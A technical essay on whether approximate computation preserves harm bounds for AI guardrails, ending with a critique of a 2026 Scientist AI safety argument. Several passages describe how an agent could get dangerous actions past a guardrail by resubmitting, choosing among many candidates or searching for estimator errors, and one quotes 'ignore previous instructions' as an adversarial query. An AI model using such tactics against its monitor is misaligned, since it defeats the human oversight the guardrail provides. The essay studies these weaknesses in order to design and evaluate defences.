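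Each of these methods works better if training has covered more theories. The usual way to widen coverage is to train off-policy, on trajectories that do not come only from the current sampler. DAG-GFlowNet stores earlier steps for reuse and sometimes adds a random arrow. But random choices rarely reach a specific complicated theory. With 20 variables, the probability that five random arrows produce one particular five-arrow graph is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) reports that this kind of exploration can also oversample a region the network has already learned and misrepresent other probable regions. It proposes a different exploration objective.

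Exploration can also slow training. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) derives a training sample requirement that grows in proportion to the mismatch between the sampling and target distributions, although Hu and colleagues point out that its losses differ from the usual ones. Their own convergence results require the training distribution to change in a controlled way, because a sudden shift can undo part of the progress. To limit this, they suggest keeping the share of random exploration fixed and reusing stored trajectories.

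Another option is to divide the search among several networks, as in *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*. Separate networks learn different parts of the space in parallel, and a further network learns how often to sample from each part. In the plant, the engineers could reserve one network for theories in which the relief valve and the sensor fail together, so that training keeps sampling those theories even while their posterior probability is low.

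## Whether a safety bound survives approximate computation

Even after these repairs, a sampler's estimate q(τ | D) differs from the posterior by some total variation distance η. A harm bound that averages over theories changes gradually with this error, but one that takes a maximum over theories can jump when the error moves a single theory across the threshold for inclusion.

### How each bound responds to the same error

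Suppose the sampler estimates the posteriors of the five theories about the plant as 0.61, 0.26, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01. The exact values are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, so η is 0.02. The table uses δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.1 on the true theory. It uses the same five priors as before for the ratio test of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas.

| Bound | Exact posterior | Estimated posterior | Largest change from an error of η |
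|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | 0.0331 | 0.0231 | η |
| Proposition 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Can jump |
| Proposition 4.3 | 4 | 2 | η / (δ · P(τ*)), here 4 |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.03 | Can jump |
| Ratio test | 0.5 | 0.5 | Can jump |

Every harm probability lies between 0 and 1, so the posterior predictive changes by at most η. An operator who knows η can therefore add it to the estimate to get an upper bound on the exact value. Here the bound is 0.0431 and the exact value is 0.0331.

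The bound from Proposition 4.5 is affected much more. Theory 4's estimated posterior is only about 0.0202 times the running total, so the theory drops out of the plausible set and the bound falls from 0.5 to 0.03. Adding η would raise it only to 0.05. An α of 0.03 was already too high for a 95% guarantee, but the bound can also fall this way at a permitted value such as 0.0049. If theory 5 had an exact posterior of 0.006 and an estimated one of 0.004, the bound would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, even though η might be only 0.002.

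In Proposition 4.3, approximation changes each product by at most η, but dividing by δ · P(τ*) multiplies that error by 200. Adding 200η to the bound makes it valid again, but the bound was already vacuous before this correction.

Proposition 3.3 selects theory 4 under either posterior, so this error does not change its bound. If the sampler had given theories 4 and 5 posteriors of only 0.005 and 0.003, theory 3 would have had the largest product and the bound would have been 0.03. With enough independent data, the bound tolerates more error. Once the true theory's exact posterior exceeds ½ + η, its estimate exceeds ½ and is the largest, so the original proof also works with the estimates. But the engineers cannot tell when the exact posterior has passed that threshold.

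A credal network has no limit for inclusion, so errors in its local credal sets cannot cause a jump in the bound. If the error in each variable's local distributions has a maximum total variation distance, the error in the upper probability of harm is at most the sum of these maximums. In the two-cause network, understating the upper probability of a faulty sensor as 0.04 instead of 0.05 lowers the bound from 0.01985 to 0.01648. In a large network, however, the sum can exceed the threshold. With 40 variables and an error of 0.001 in each, the sum is 0.04.

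All the posterior-based bounds also require the probability of harm under each theory. If the program understates these probabilities by at most κ, adding κ to the final bound keeps it valid. If the program uses an outer approximation for each theory, the bound needs no correction.

### A one-sided repair

Bengio and colleagues list conservative correction for a learned predictor's errors as an open problem. I derive a partial answer from their Proposition 4.2.

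Suppose the estimate never understates the true theory's posterior by more than a factor of 1 − ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the exact posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. Whenever both statements hold,

q(τ* | D) ≥ (1 − ε) · P(τ* | D) ≥ (1 − ε) · δ · P(τ*)

The guardrail keeps every theory whose *estimated* posterior is at least (1 − ε) · δ · P(τ*). The set then contains the true theory, so the maximum harm probability over the set is at least the true harm probability. The repaired bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for all times and actions at once. If the assumption about the estimate fails with probability γ, the guarantee weakens to 1 − δ − γ.

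In the example, the sampler halved theory 4's posterior, so ε = 0.5 is enough whichever theory is true. With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.1, the limit is 0.0025. The posteriors of all five theories exceed this limit, so the bound is 0.9, which matches the bound from Proposition 4.5 with the exact posterior and a permitted α.

The repair only corrects for understating the true theory's posterior, because only that error can break the bound. Overstating a false theory's posterior may add an overly pessimistic theory to the set, which makes the guardrail less useful but not less safe. Allowing for more error can also enlarge the set. An ε of 0.9 lowers the limit tenfold, so up to ten times as many theories can qualify, and the guardrail has to search all of them for the worst case.

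The operator still needs a lower limit on the true theory's prior. The ratio test avoids this requirement, and the same correction works for it. The operator keeps each theory whose estimated posterior is at least (1 − ε) · δ times its own prior.

An additive error is much harder to tolerate. If the operator knows only that the total variation distance is at most η, the true theory's estimated posterior could be as low as δ · P(τ*) − η. A cutoff at that value excludes theories only if it is positive. Otherwise every theory qualifies, including those the sampler has never drawn. With a prior of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, η must be below 0.005, and the η of 0.02 in the example is four times that limit. With a prior of 2⁻²⁰, η must be below 4.8 × 10⁻⁸.

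If the engineers can limit the error in both directions, they can also turn it into a credal set. Suppose each estimated weight in the example is between half and twice the correct one, before rescaling the weights to add up to 1. The highest predictive probability then comes from doubling the weights of theories 4 and 5 and halving the others:

(2 × 0.019 + 0.5 × 0.00413) / (2 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 0.0735

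This is safely above the exact 0.0331. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) works with sets of this kind, which statisticians call density ratio classes. A program can update the whole class on new data just by multiplying its lower and upper limits by the likelihood. In that paper, the limits describe doubt about the prior. They would cover a neural network's error only if someone could show that the error stays within them.

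### Theories that the sampler has not found

In practice, a guardrail takes its maximum over the theories that the sampler has found. These are only part of the plausible set, so their maximum cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set. This inner approximation can justify rejecting an action, but approving one requires evidence about the missing theories.

Sampling frequencies are also a poor test of whether a theory the sampler has found belongs in the set. In 1,000 exact draws, theory 5 appears ten times on average, but it has about a 3% chance of appearing four times or fewer. Its estimated posterior would then be at most 0.004, below the limit of 0.005.

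If the program can compute each theory's score, the prior times the likelihood, it can avoid this problem. It adds up the scores of all *distinct* theories found and divides each score by the total. The total omits the unfound theories, so it cannot exceed the true normalizing constant, and the resulting posteriors can only be too high. Suppose the program has found theories 1, 2 and 4:

| Theory | Exact posterior | Estimate from found theories |
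|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.674 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.281 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.045 |

For every theory found, ε is zero, so the program will not wrongly exclude any of them. It has to count each theory only once, because repeated draws would inflate the total and make the posteriors too low. But theory 5 is still missing, so the bound is 0.5 instead of 0.9. In the repair's terms, an unfound theory has an estimated posterior of zero and an ε of 1.

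The direction of the error also matters when the program can only estimate likelihoods, as it must for theories with many unobserved variables. Variational methods usually give a lower bound on the likelihood. Using a lower bound for the total is safe, but using one for the theory being tested could exclude a theory that belongs in the set. A sound test therefore divides an *upper* bound on the theory's score by a *lower* bound on the total.

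### Ruling out what nobody has found

To approve an action, the guardrail needs a limit on what the unfound theories could contribute. Li, Nguyen and Lu (2026), in *Regional summaries of Bayesian model uncertainty*, divide the space of theories into regions and compute lower and upper bounds on the total score of each region. If the retained regions have a total score of at least L and the omitted regions have a total score of at most U, the omitted theories have a combined posterior probability of at most U / (L + U). Li, Nguyen and Lu also show that the total variation distance between the posterior and its restriction to the retained regions equals the posterior probability of the omitted theories.

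The operator can bound the predictive by assuming that every omitted theory predicts certain harm. With theories 3 and 5 missing, the omitted probability is 0.11, so the predictive is at most 0.0211 + 0.11 = 0.1311. For the worst case, the omitted probability must be smaller than δ times the true theory's prior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior exceeds the total omitted probability, so the true theory is among those retained.

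Li and colleagues also prove that a region's total score can be estimated with a number of samples that depends on how much the scores vary, not on how many theories the region contains. If the highest score in a region is at most ten times the lowest, their inequality implies that about 15,000 uniform samples give the total to within 10% at 95% confidence, whether the region contains a million theories or 10¹⁸. If the highest score can be a million times the lowest, the inequality requires about 2 × 10¹⁴ samples. This is the rare-theory problem again, since sampling could miss one theory with an unusually high score among many with low scores. Their regional bounds remain valid when the program chooses where to sample and when to stop as it runs. But their experiments on Bayesian networks start from supplied regional probabilities, so they don't test whether a program could find these probabilities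 for a large space of graphs.

The worst-case bound needs only an upper limit on the score of any *single* theory in a region, not the region's total score. (This argument is also mine.) Suppose the found theories have a total score of 10⁻⁴⁰ and no theory in a region scores above 10⁻⁴⁹. Each theory there then has a posterior of at most 10⁻⁹. If δ times the true theory's prior is 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, the guardrail can ignore the region, even if it contains 100,000 theories with a combined posterior of 10⁻⁴. It can also ignore any region in which no theory gives a probability of harm above the action's threshold.

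This gives a branch-and-bound search over theories, much like the one for credal networks. The program rules out a region if upper limits show that its scores or harm probabilities are low enough, and otherwise splits it. If time runs out before every region is ruled out, the program rejects the action. The guarantee does not depend on the sampler, which only helps the program find high scores early. It is hard to obtain upper limits that are both valid and low enough to rule out any region, and I know of no demonstration for theories as complex as those Scientist AI would need.

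Conformal methods use held-out calibration samples to set the size of a region. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (2025) constructs sets whose expected posterior probability is at least a chosen level, for any number of calibration samples. This guarantee requires the samples to come from the distribution the set is meant to cover. If a neural sampler never draws theory 5, the guarantee applies to a distribution without theory 5. Even with samples from the exact posterior, a set that covers 99% of it could omit theory 5.

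### When an agent selects the guardrail's errors

Suppose that in tests, the guardrail wrongly approves an action whose risk is above the threshold on one ordinary proposal in 10,000. If an agent favours actions with understated risk and makes each such proposal up to M times more frequent, the failure rate can rise M-fold:

| How the agent chooses | M | Wrong approvals per proposal |
|---|---|---|
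| Makes ordinary proposals | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Makes 100 ordinary proposals and submits the one it prefers | At most 100 | At most 1 in 100 |
| Searches until it finds an error | Up to 10,000 | Up to every one |

The failure rate among *approved* actions is higher still. If the guardrail approves only 1% of ordinary proposals and wrongly approves one proposal in 10,000, then one approved action in 100 is too dangerous.

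An action whose harm probability exceeds the threshold can pass the guardrail even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive it. Suppose 100 actions all have a true harm probability of 0.02, and the guardrail's estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.005. Each action has a 2.3% chance of an estimate below the threshold of 0.01. But the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is about 90%, so an agent that needs only one approval will usually get it.

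An agent can also exploit randomness in the guardrail. If the guardrail draws 100 new theories for every check, theory 5 is missing from 37% of the checks. If only theory 5 predicts that an action is dangerous, an agent that keeps resubmitting the action needs fewer than three attempts on average to get it approved. The guardrail can prevent this by storing the theories that led to past rejections and including them in later checks. If it uses one fixed sample instead, resubmission does not help, but an agent that learns which theories are missing can look for actions that are harmful only under those.

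Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Proposition 4.5 and its one-sided repair cover all actions at once, so they hold whichever action the agent selects. This requires a posterior estimate that does not take the proposed action as an input, and harm probabilities that are exact or too high for every action. A network that predicts the probability of harm directly from the action meets neither condition, and the agent can search for inputs on which it is wrong.

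### Safety margins and abstention

The simplest remedy is to compare the estimate with a stricter threshold. In the 2026 design for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues argue that if the Predictor's error is at most a known amount on nearly all queries, a guardrail can apply the threshold correctly by leaving a margin of that size. If the threshold is 0.01 and the error is at most 0.002, the guardrail approves actions with an estimate below 0.008. If the threshold is 0.0001, the same margin prevents it from approving anything. They leave the size of the error to future work, and selection remains a problem.

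Where a margin should go also depends on the bound. For the predictive, it should go on the final number. For a maximum over a plausible set, it is far more effective to lower the limit for including a theory in the set, as the one-sided repair does. In the five-theory example, a margin on the final number would have had to be 0.47.

Abstention means not relying on the guardrail's estimate when there are signs that it is poor, such as a low effective sample size, disagreement between separately trained networks, or a wide gap between inner and outer approximations. Abstention helps only with errors that produce such signs.

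Rejecting an action also has to be safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and they note that other settings need a separate analysis. For example, rejecting a proposal to open a relief valve could cause an explosion.

### Calibration on held-out cases

Engineers can estimate how often a guardrail fails by testing it on cases it has not seen. *COIN* (2025) does this for language models that answer a question only when their uncertainty is below a threshold. It uses held-out questions to compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper confidence limit on the failure rate that is valid for any sample size. Getting this bound down to 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. If selection could make failures 100 times more frequent, keeping the final rate below 10⁻⁴ takes about 3 million such cases, and engineers also have to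 know that selection cannot raise the rate by more than a factor of 100.

More tests reduce only part of the error in an estimate of remaining risk. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) splits this error into three parts: a wrong distribution of scenarios, a wrong model, and too few samples. Simulating a million plant days reduces the error from too few samples, but not the error from a simulator that omits a shared power supply or an agent that brings about situations the simulator rarely produces.

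Another approach is to train the neural network to be conservative. Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, replace the average loss over simulated examples with the worst average loss over all distributions within a certain distance of those examples. They prove that if this distance is large enough, the worst-case loss is, with high probability, an upper bound on the network's true average loss. This bound limits how far the network's coverage can be from the claimed level.

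The theorem's guarantee does not apply to the version they use. The distance that would guarantee the bound is "far too conservative in practice", so they choose a smaller one using validation data. They also simplify the objective by dropping a term they expect to be negligible. In tests on four standard problems, the method generally improved coverage, but on a predator–prey model with 1,024 simulations the posterior remained slightly overconfident. On a cosmology problem with 900 training simulations, ordinary training was severely overconfident and the new method came closest to correct coverage. With a fixed distance, training took about 1.25 times as long as ordinary training on a graphics processor, but choosing the distance raised the total time in one case from 93 to 1,521 seconds.

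I would use such training as a better starting point, not as a certificate, because its guarantee covers only an average over datasets. It is also easier to keep a posterior cautious during training than to make it cautious again after it has become overconfident. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* describes how methods that use their current posterior to choose new simulations can become more overconfident with each round, because they never simulate the cases that would correct them.

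*Prior- and likelihood-free probabilistic inference with finite-sample calibration guarantees* (2026) constructs upper and lower probabilities directly, without needing an accurate posterior. For any true claim, the chance that the method assigns it an upper probability of α or less is at most α, whatever the sample size. The guarantee also covers quantities that depend on the unknown parameters, which could include the probability of harm. A harm bound would then be the highest harm probability among the parameter values that remain plausible. Finding it is again an optimization problem, and a program that stops at a lower local maximum would return a bound that is too low.

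### Separate certificates

A certificate is most useful when checking it does not require trusting the network. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) separates the safety proof from the statistical inference. Engineers first prove that a controller is safe whenever certain parameters are valid bounds on unknown quantities. While the system runs, statistical inference supplies these bounds, and the program replaces a bound only when it finds a tighter one.

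For example, suppose a sensor measures 80 °C at a point 2 metres from a weld, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the engineers know that the temperature changes by at most 3 °C per metre. The temperature at the weld is then at most

80 + 3 × 2 + 3.09 × 1 = 89.09 °C

with a failure probability of 0.001. The proof covers everything that follows from this number. The remaining risk lies in the noise model, the limit of 3 °C per metre, and the accumulated failure probability of all the bounds the system uses. A neural network can propose actions in such a system without weakening the proof.

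Control engineers also certify neural networks after training. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) describes a network that imitates a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step. The check runs the system from random starting states and compares the network's outputs with the optimal ones along each whole path. A run succeeds if the largest error stays below a limit that earlier proofs show to be safe. A concentration inequality then converts the share of successful runs into a lower bound on the probability of success.

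This works because the engineers can compute the exact answer offline by solving the optimization problem for each test state, however slowly. For a posterior over 10⁷² graphs, no exact answer is available for comparison. The certificate also applies only to starting states drawn from the same distribution as the test states.

### A checklist for judging a reported bound

Someone who receives a harm bound along with a claim that it is safe to act on can ask for the following:

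1. **The quantity.** Find out whether the number estimates a posterior predictive, a maximum over plausible theories, or an upper probability over a credal set. A predictive does not bound the risk under the true theory.
2. **The direction of the error.** Ask for a proof that the computed number cannot be too low. Local search, ApproxLP and a maximum over samples do not meet this requirement.
3. **The limit for inclusion.** For a plausible set, check α against δ and the lowest prior the true theory might have. Ask who chose that prior and whether they did so before seeing the bound.
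4. **The size and type of the error.** A relative error in the true theory's posterior is manageable. If the report gives only a total variation distance, compare it with δ times the prior.
5. **The missing theories.** Ask what rules out a dangerous theory that the program never found. A large number of samples is not an answer unless it is large compared with one divided by the smallest posterior that matters.
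6. **The test cases.** Check how many cases had a high true risk, how the testers knew the true risk, and whether anyone adjusted the guardrail after seeing the results.
7. **The source of the proposals.** If the agent can see the guardrail's decisions, retry, or choose among many candidates, an average error rate is not enough. Ask for a bound that holds for all actions, or for a defensible limit on M.
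8. **The total over time.** Add up the failure probabilities of every component and the allowed risk of every action. Bengio and colleagues warn that many acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect, so a limit for each action does not by itself limit the whole run.
9. **The age of the data.** Find out which observations the posterior includes, and recompute a few recent decisions with the latest records.
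10. **The fallback.** Ask what happens when the computation runs out of time or the checks disagree, and whether that response is safe in the situation at hand.

If items 2 and 5 have no satisfactory answer, I would treat the number as an estimate of risk, not a bound. It can still help to rank actions or decide which ones to examine more closely, but it does not justify approving an action whose failure would be unacceptable.

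## The 2026 argument for a safe but approximate predictor

A harm bound concerns the risk of one proposed action. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026), which describes the Predictor, instead examines how likely training is to produce an imperfect network whose errors combine into serious harm.

Some harms require many wrong answers that fit together. For example, a guardrail that checks a mental-health chatbot might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 healthy users before all of them were severely harmed. Bengio and colleagues argue that accidental errors rarely form such a pattern, and that their training method does not encourage it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee".

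### Training that ignores consequences

The loss is zero only for the exact posterior, but in practice training always stops at some positive loss. Many networks have the same loss, so it matters which of them training tends to produce.

Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of deploying the Predictor's answers. The ban covers the loss, the weight updates and the choice of which saved version to release. For example, a developer may not choose the version whose forecasts turned out best after release, because a network can also score well by influencing events. Later observations may be used only as data for a future training run. The Predictor can still learn to *predict* consequences, which a guardrail needs it to do.

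The formal version of this idea is called consequence invariance. It concerns relabellings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats two predictors alike whenever they differ only by such a relabelling. A predictor is consequence-invariant if no such relabelling changes its answers, and the exact posterior has this property.

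In one example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and forecasting a step in either direction makes that step more probable. To steer the number to 10, a predictor would forecast steps to the right when the number is below 10 and steps to the left when it is above 10. But swapping left and right gives an equally probable set of futures, so a consequence-invariant predictor must push in opposite directions at mirror positions. If it pushes right at 5, it has to push left at −5, away from 10.

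Steering toward 0 passes this test, because 0 is its own mirror image. A predictor that gives the same answer to every question also passes, so an invariant predictor can still be inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence-invariant training is a strong requirement and hard to verify from a network's outputs. They leave its exact relation to the informal ban for future work.

### What counts as a dangerous predictor

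The paper's guardrail compares the estimated log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.01095, the log-odds rise by about 2.4. The guardrail withholds the answer if the rise is at least α. This α is unrelated to the α that defines a plausible set.

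Such a limit does not cap the probability of harm. With α = 1, the guardrail blocks a rise from 0.001 to 0.003 but allows one from 0.3 to 0.46.

Bengio and colleagues then consider the whole deployment. Developers choose a harmful event H and a limit A_safe. A predictor is dangerous if using it with the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with never answering.

The probabilities in this definition come from the exact posterior, not from the true theory. In the sensor example, the posterior predictive was about half the true risk if the high-rate theory was correct. Anyone who relies on the result therefore needs a separate argument that the posterior is close enough to the truth.

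A guardrail that uses the exact posterior can also fail over a long deployment. If α is 0.1, it releases 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05. If these increases add up, they total 5, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 148. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that a guardrail based on the exact posterior keeps the whole deployment within A_safe. Without this assumption, training that works as intended could still produce a dangerous predictor.

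### Theorem 5.26

The theorem groups predictors into loss bands, which are narrow ranges of training loss, and uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band among randomly initialized networks.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any training step.

The theorem states that at every step of training

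P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

Within each band, the dangerous share is at most C_bad times its initial value, which is at most R_shell. The overall probability is an average of these shares, weighted by how often training is in each band, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

The following numbers are invented to show the calculation:

| Loss band | Dangerous share before training | Increase during training | Dangerous share at this step | Probability of being in the band |
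|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10⁻⁹ | 1× | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 |
| Medium | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 20× | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.6 |
| Low | 10⁻⁸ | 50× | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 |

Here R_shell is 10⁻⁸. If no other step produces a larger increase, C_bad is 50 and the bound is 5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with a weighted average of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. If training instead multiplied the share of dangerous networks in the low band by 10⁸, every network there would be dangerous, and the bound would be 1.

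Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once C_bad is given. The same inequality could hold for a network trained to cause harm, but C_bad would then be too large for the bound to be useful. They expect C_bad to be small because of consequence-invariant training, which the proof does not require.

### The theorem compared with a bound for one action

The theorem can support a statement about the risk of a whole deployment, without adding up the risks of separate actions. Suppose H has posterior probability 0.001 if the system never answers, and A_safe is 0.69, which allows the odds of H to double. With the invented bound above, the posterior probability of H is at most about 0.002, plus a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance that training produced a dangerous predictor.

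The 5 × 10⁻⁷ is a probability over training runs, which differ in their random starting weights and in the order of the data. Any particular network is either dangerous or not, and copies of it installed at 1,000 sites will all be the same in this respect.

When an agent proposes to raise the pressure in a vessel, the operator needs a bound on the risk of that action. An outer approximation over a credal network can establish that the risk is below 0.01 if the model is right. Theorem 5.26 gives no number for any single action, and a predictor that is not dangerous in the theorem's sense may still be badly wrong about this one.

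Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that one mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, unless the mistake is very large. The argument may not cover an explosion at the plant, since a single wrong approval could cause one. Predictors that make one such error need not be rare, so R_shell need not be small.

### Are coordinated errors rare?

Bengio and colleagues give a rough calculation for the chatbot. If 10,000 errors are necessary, 1% of predictors make any given one, and the errors are independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes them all. They stress that 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Bengio similarly argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

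An appendix to the 2026 paper develops the idea geometrically, treating a predictor's errors as a vector with one coordinate for each query. In the simplest case, the vector is equally likely to point in any direction. If 100 of 10,000 queries are critical for safety, they then account for 1% of the squared error on average. The appendix's inequality bounds the probability that they account for 2% or more at about 3 × 10⁻⁹. With a million queries, of which 10,000 are critical, the bound is about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

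However, a neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so its errors are correlated. If the 10,000 queries behave like only 100 independent ones, one of which is critical, the same inequality gives a limit of 0.82, which is almost no restriction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail if dangerous errors line up with directions in which the loss hardly changes.

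A single fault can also cause all the necessary errors. If one network in a million treats every chatbot reply as harmless, R_shell is at least about one in a million in some loss band, however many replies it takes to cause harm. (The redundant sensors with a shared power supply were a similar case.)

The paper's guardrail can fail in this way if a network gives the same probability of harm whether or not the system releases an answer. The estimated rise is then zero, so the guardrail withholds nothing for any positive α. Bengio and colleagues suggest that starting with all probabilities near 0.5 protects against underestimating harm. That would help a guardrail that checks the probability itself, but this one checks the difference between two probabilities, which is close to zero when both are near 0.5.

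Such a network may well be dangerous by the paper's definition if it guards an agent that often proposes dangerous actions. This would probably be most common in high-loss bands, which a developer would not deploy from. But R_shell is a maximum over all bands, so those bands would still make the bound useless. The appendix gives a refined version of the theorem that weights each band by the probability that training is in it, which largely avoids this problem for networks late in training.

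### Does training favour dangerous predictors?

Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares arguments from rarity with the creationist argument that working proteins could not have arisen at random because almost none of the possible arrangements of a protein work. The essay is not about Theorem 5.26, but the comparison shows why R_shell is not enough. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training is supposed to find them.

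Bengio and colleagues answer this kind of objection with C_bad. They argue that the training signal leads toward accuracy but not toward coordinated harm, so any increase in the dangerous share would have to come from accidental correlations with things that affect training, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss. They do not report a measurement of this increase, but they expect it to depend on how many coordinated errors the harm requires rather than on the vastly larger number of possible queries.

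Such a correlation can arise in ordinary ways. A network may learn that harm is rare before it learns what causes harm, and until then it would give low estimates for safe and dangerous actions alike. Its errors would all be underestimates of harm, even though nobody rewarded it for letting harm happen. Since the loss also penalizes these errors, further training should reduce them if safety-relevant queries come up often enough. Bengio and colleagues require training to give such queries a chosen minimum weight.

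An older dispute is about goal-directed networks. In the discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one side argues that the best predictor of the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules. A critic replies that developers normally fit a model to past observations and extrapolate it, so we need not assume it contains an agent. If the first side is right, consequentialists could be common among low-loss networks, which would raise R_shell. If training is also biased toward them over other networks with the same loss, C_bad would be large too.

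### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues also make a claim about how often confident answers are wrong. They call a predictor epistemically cautious if it rarely has confidence that the posterior does not support. For a chosen number ρ, an answer fails if the Predictor's probability is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior probability is more than ρ away from the same end. With ρ = 0.02, this gives:

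| Posterior probability of harm | Predictor's estimate | Failure of caution? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0331 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 0.0331 | 0.015 | No, because the estimate is not below 0.01 |
| 0.015 | 0.005 | No, because the posterior is not above 0.02 |

In the last row, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would approve an action that it should reject according to the posterior. Even perfect caution at this ρ would not prevent that error.

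Assumption 4.13 is that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries that arise in use as training continues. Errors of more than ρ/2 on these queries therefore eventually become rare. Every failure involves such an error, so the share of failures among these queries goes to zero (Proposition 4.14).

The proposition therefore adds little to its assumption, which Bengio and colleagues do not derive from the training objective. The assumption is demanding when the threshold is small. Detecting confident errors around a threshold of 10⁻⁴ requires a ρ of about 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the proof only works if errors are below 10⁻⁴ on nearly all queries.

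The result applies to the distribution of queries as a whole, not to each query. If a question makes up one in a billion queries, the predictor can keep getting it wrong until its overall error rate falls below one in a billion. It may never correct its answer to a question that has probability zero under the assumed distribution. Bengio and colleagues compare such cases to established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach new conditions. An agent that searches for the predictor's errors can make such questions common.

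Convergence also gives a simpler safety result. If the Predictor approaches the posterior, and a guardrail based on the exact posterior is adequate, then the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. The 2026 argument includes this result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. An operator cannot use it to determine whether the network has trained for long enough.

### Intractable posteriors and the limits of the argument

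Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody can compute the exact posterior. They say that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computation, and that conservative margins and abstention can handle the remaining error. They also argue that approximation error alone does not create a reward for steering the world.

This last point is reasonable, but it concerns motives, and an honest mistake can let a dangerous action pass just as deception can. An operator also needs to measure computational uncertainty to set a margin, and the paper leaves that measurement to future work.

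In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio proposed that the Predictor also estimate a confidence interval for each answer, so that the guardrail can reject questions whose answers are unreliable. But a neural network would have to learn those intervals too, and an agent might find questions where both the answer and its interval are wrong.

The paper and the press release exclude several other problems from the argument:

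- isolated honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people;
- adversarial queries, such as text written to manipulate the Predictor;
- agents built on top of the Predictor, and groups of Predictors that interact;
- a prior or dataset that someone has designed to produce harmful results;
- corrections for finite data and finite computation.

The exclusion of adversarial queries matters most for guardrails. In the press release, LawZero's Iulian Serban describes Scientist AI as the ideal solution for monitoring frontier AI systems, and those systems may well search for weaknesses in their monitor. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to give some protection, because the Predictor would treat "ignore previous instructions" as something someone wrote rather than as a command. They do not claim that this stops attacks on the training data or on contextualization itself.

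The network may also represent facts internally that it never expresses in words. Bengio and colleagues consider the problem of extracting these facts, known as eliciting latent knowledge, only partly solved. They argue that the theorem does not need a full solution, because hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to a coordinated pattern of errors, and their argument already counts such patterns.

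### Proposed tests and published criticism

Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to test their assumptions. Researchers could train many networks from independent random starts, sort them into bands by loss, and search each band for dangerous networks. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it. If 3,000 independent networks from one band included no dangerous ones, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.1% of networks in that band are dangerous. They would also need a way to recognise a dangerous network, but the definition of "dangerous" depends on an exact posterior that nobody can compute.

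R_shell is especially hard to measure at low loss because it describes randomly initialized networks, and practically none of these have a loss as low as a trained network's. Bengio and colleagues suggest methods from statistical physics for estimating how many networks exist at each level of loss. They also suggest stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to training to sample from a distribution of networks.

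For C_bad, they propose checking whether gradients, curvature or other information available during training can predict which networks in the same loss band are dangerous. Researchers would have to use a substitute for danger, such as systematically low harm estimates on a small problem with a known posterior. If the predictions worked well, C_bad could be large.

None of these experiments seems to have appeared by December 2026. LawZero's research page lists no test of the theorem, though its list of papers is incomplete. The case for a small C_bad · R_shell therefore rests on structural arguments, and nobody has published an estimate of either factor for a real network.

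There also seems to be no published critique of the theorem so far. A forum post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, makes two criticisms of the earlier proposal that still apply. One is that a truthful answer can be dangerous. For example, a Scientist AI asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent. The 2026 design would rely on the guardrail to withhold such an answer, so safety would depend on how well the Predictor estimates the harm from releasing it.

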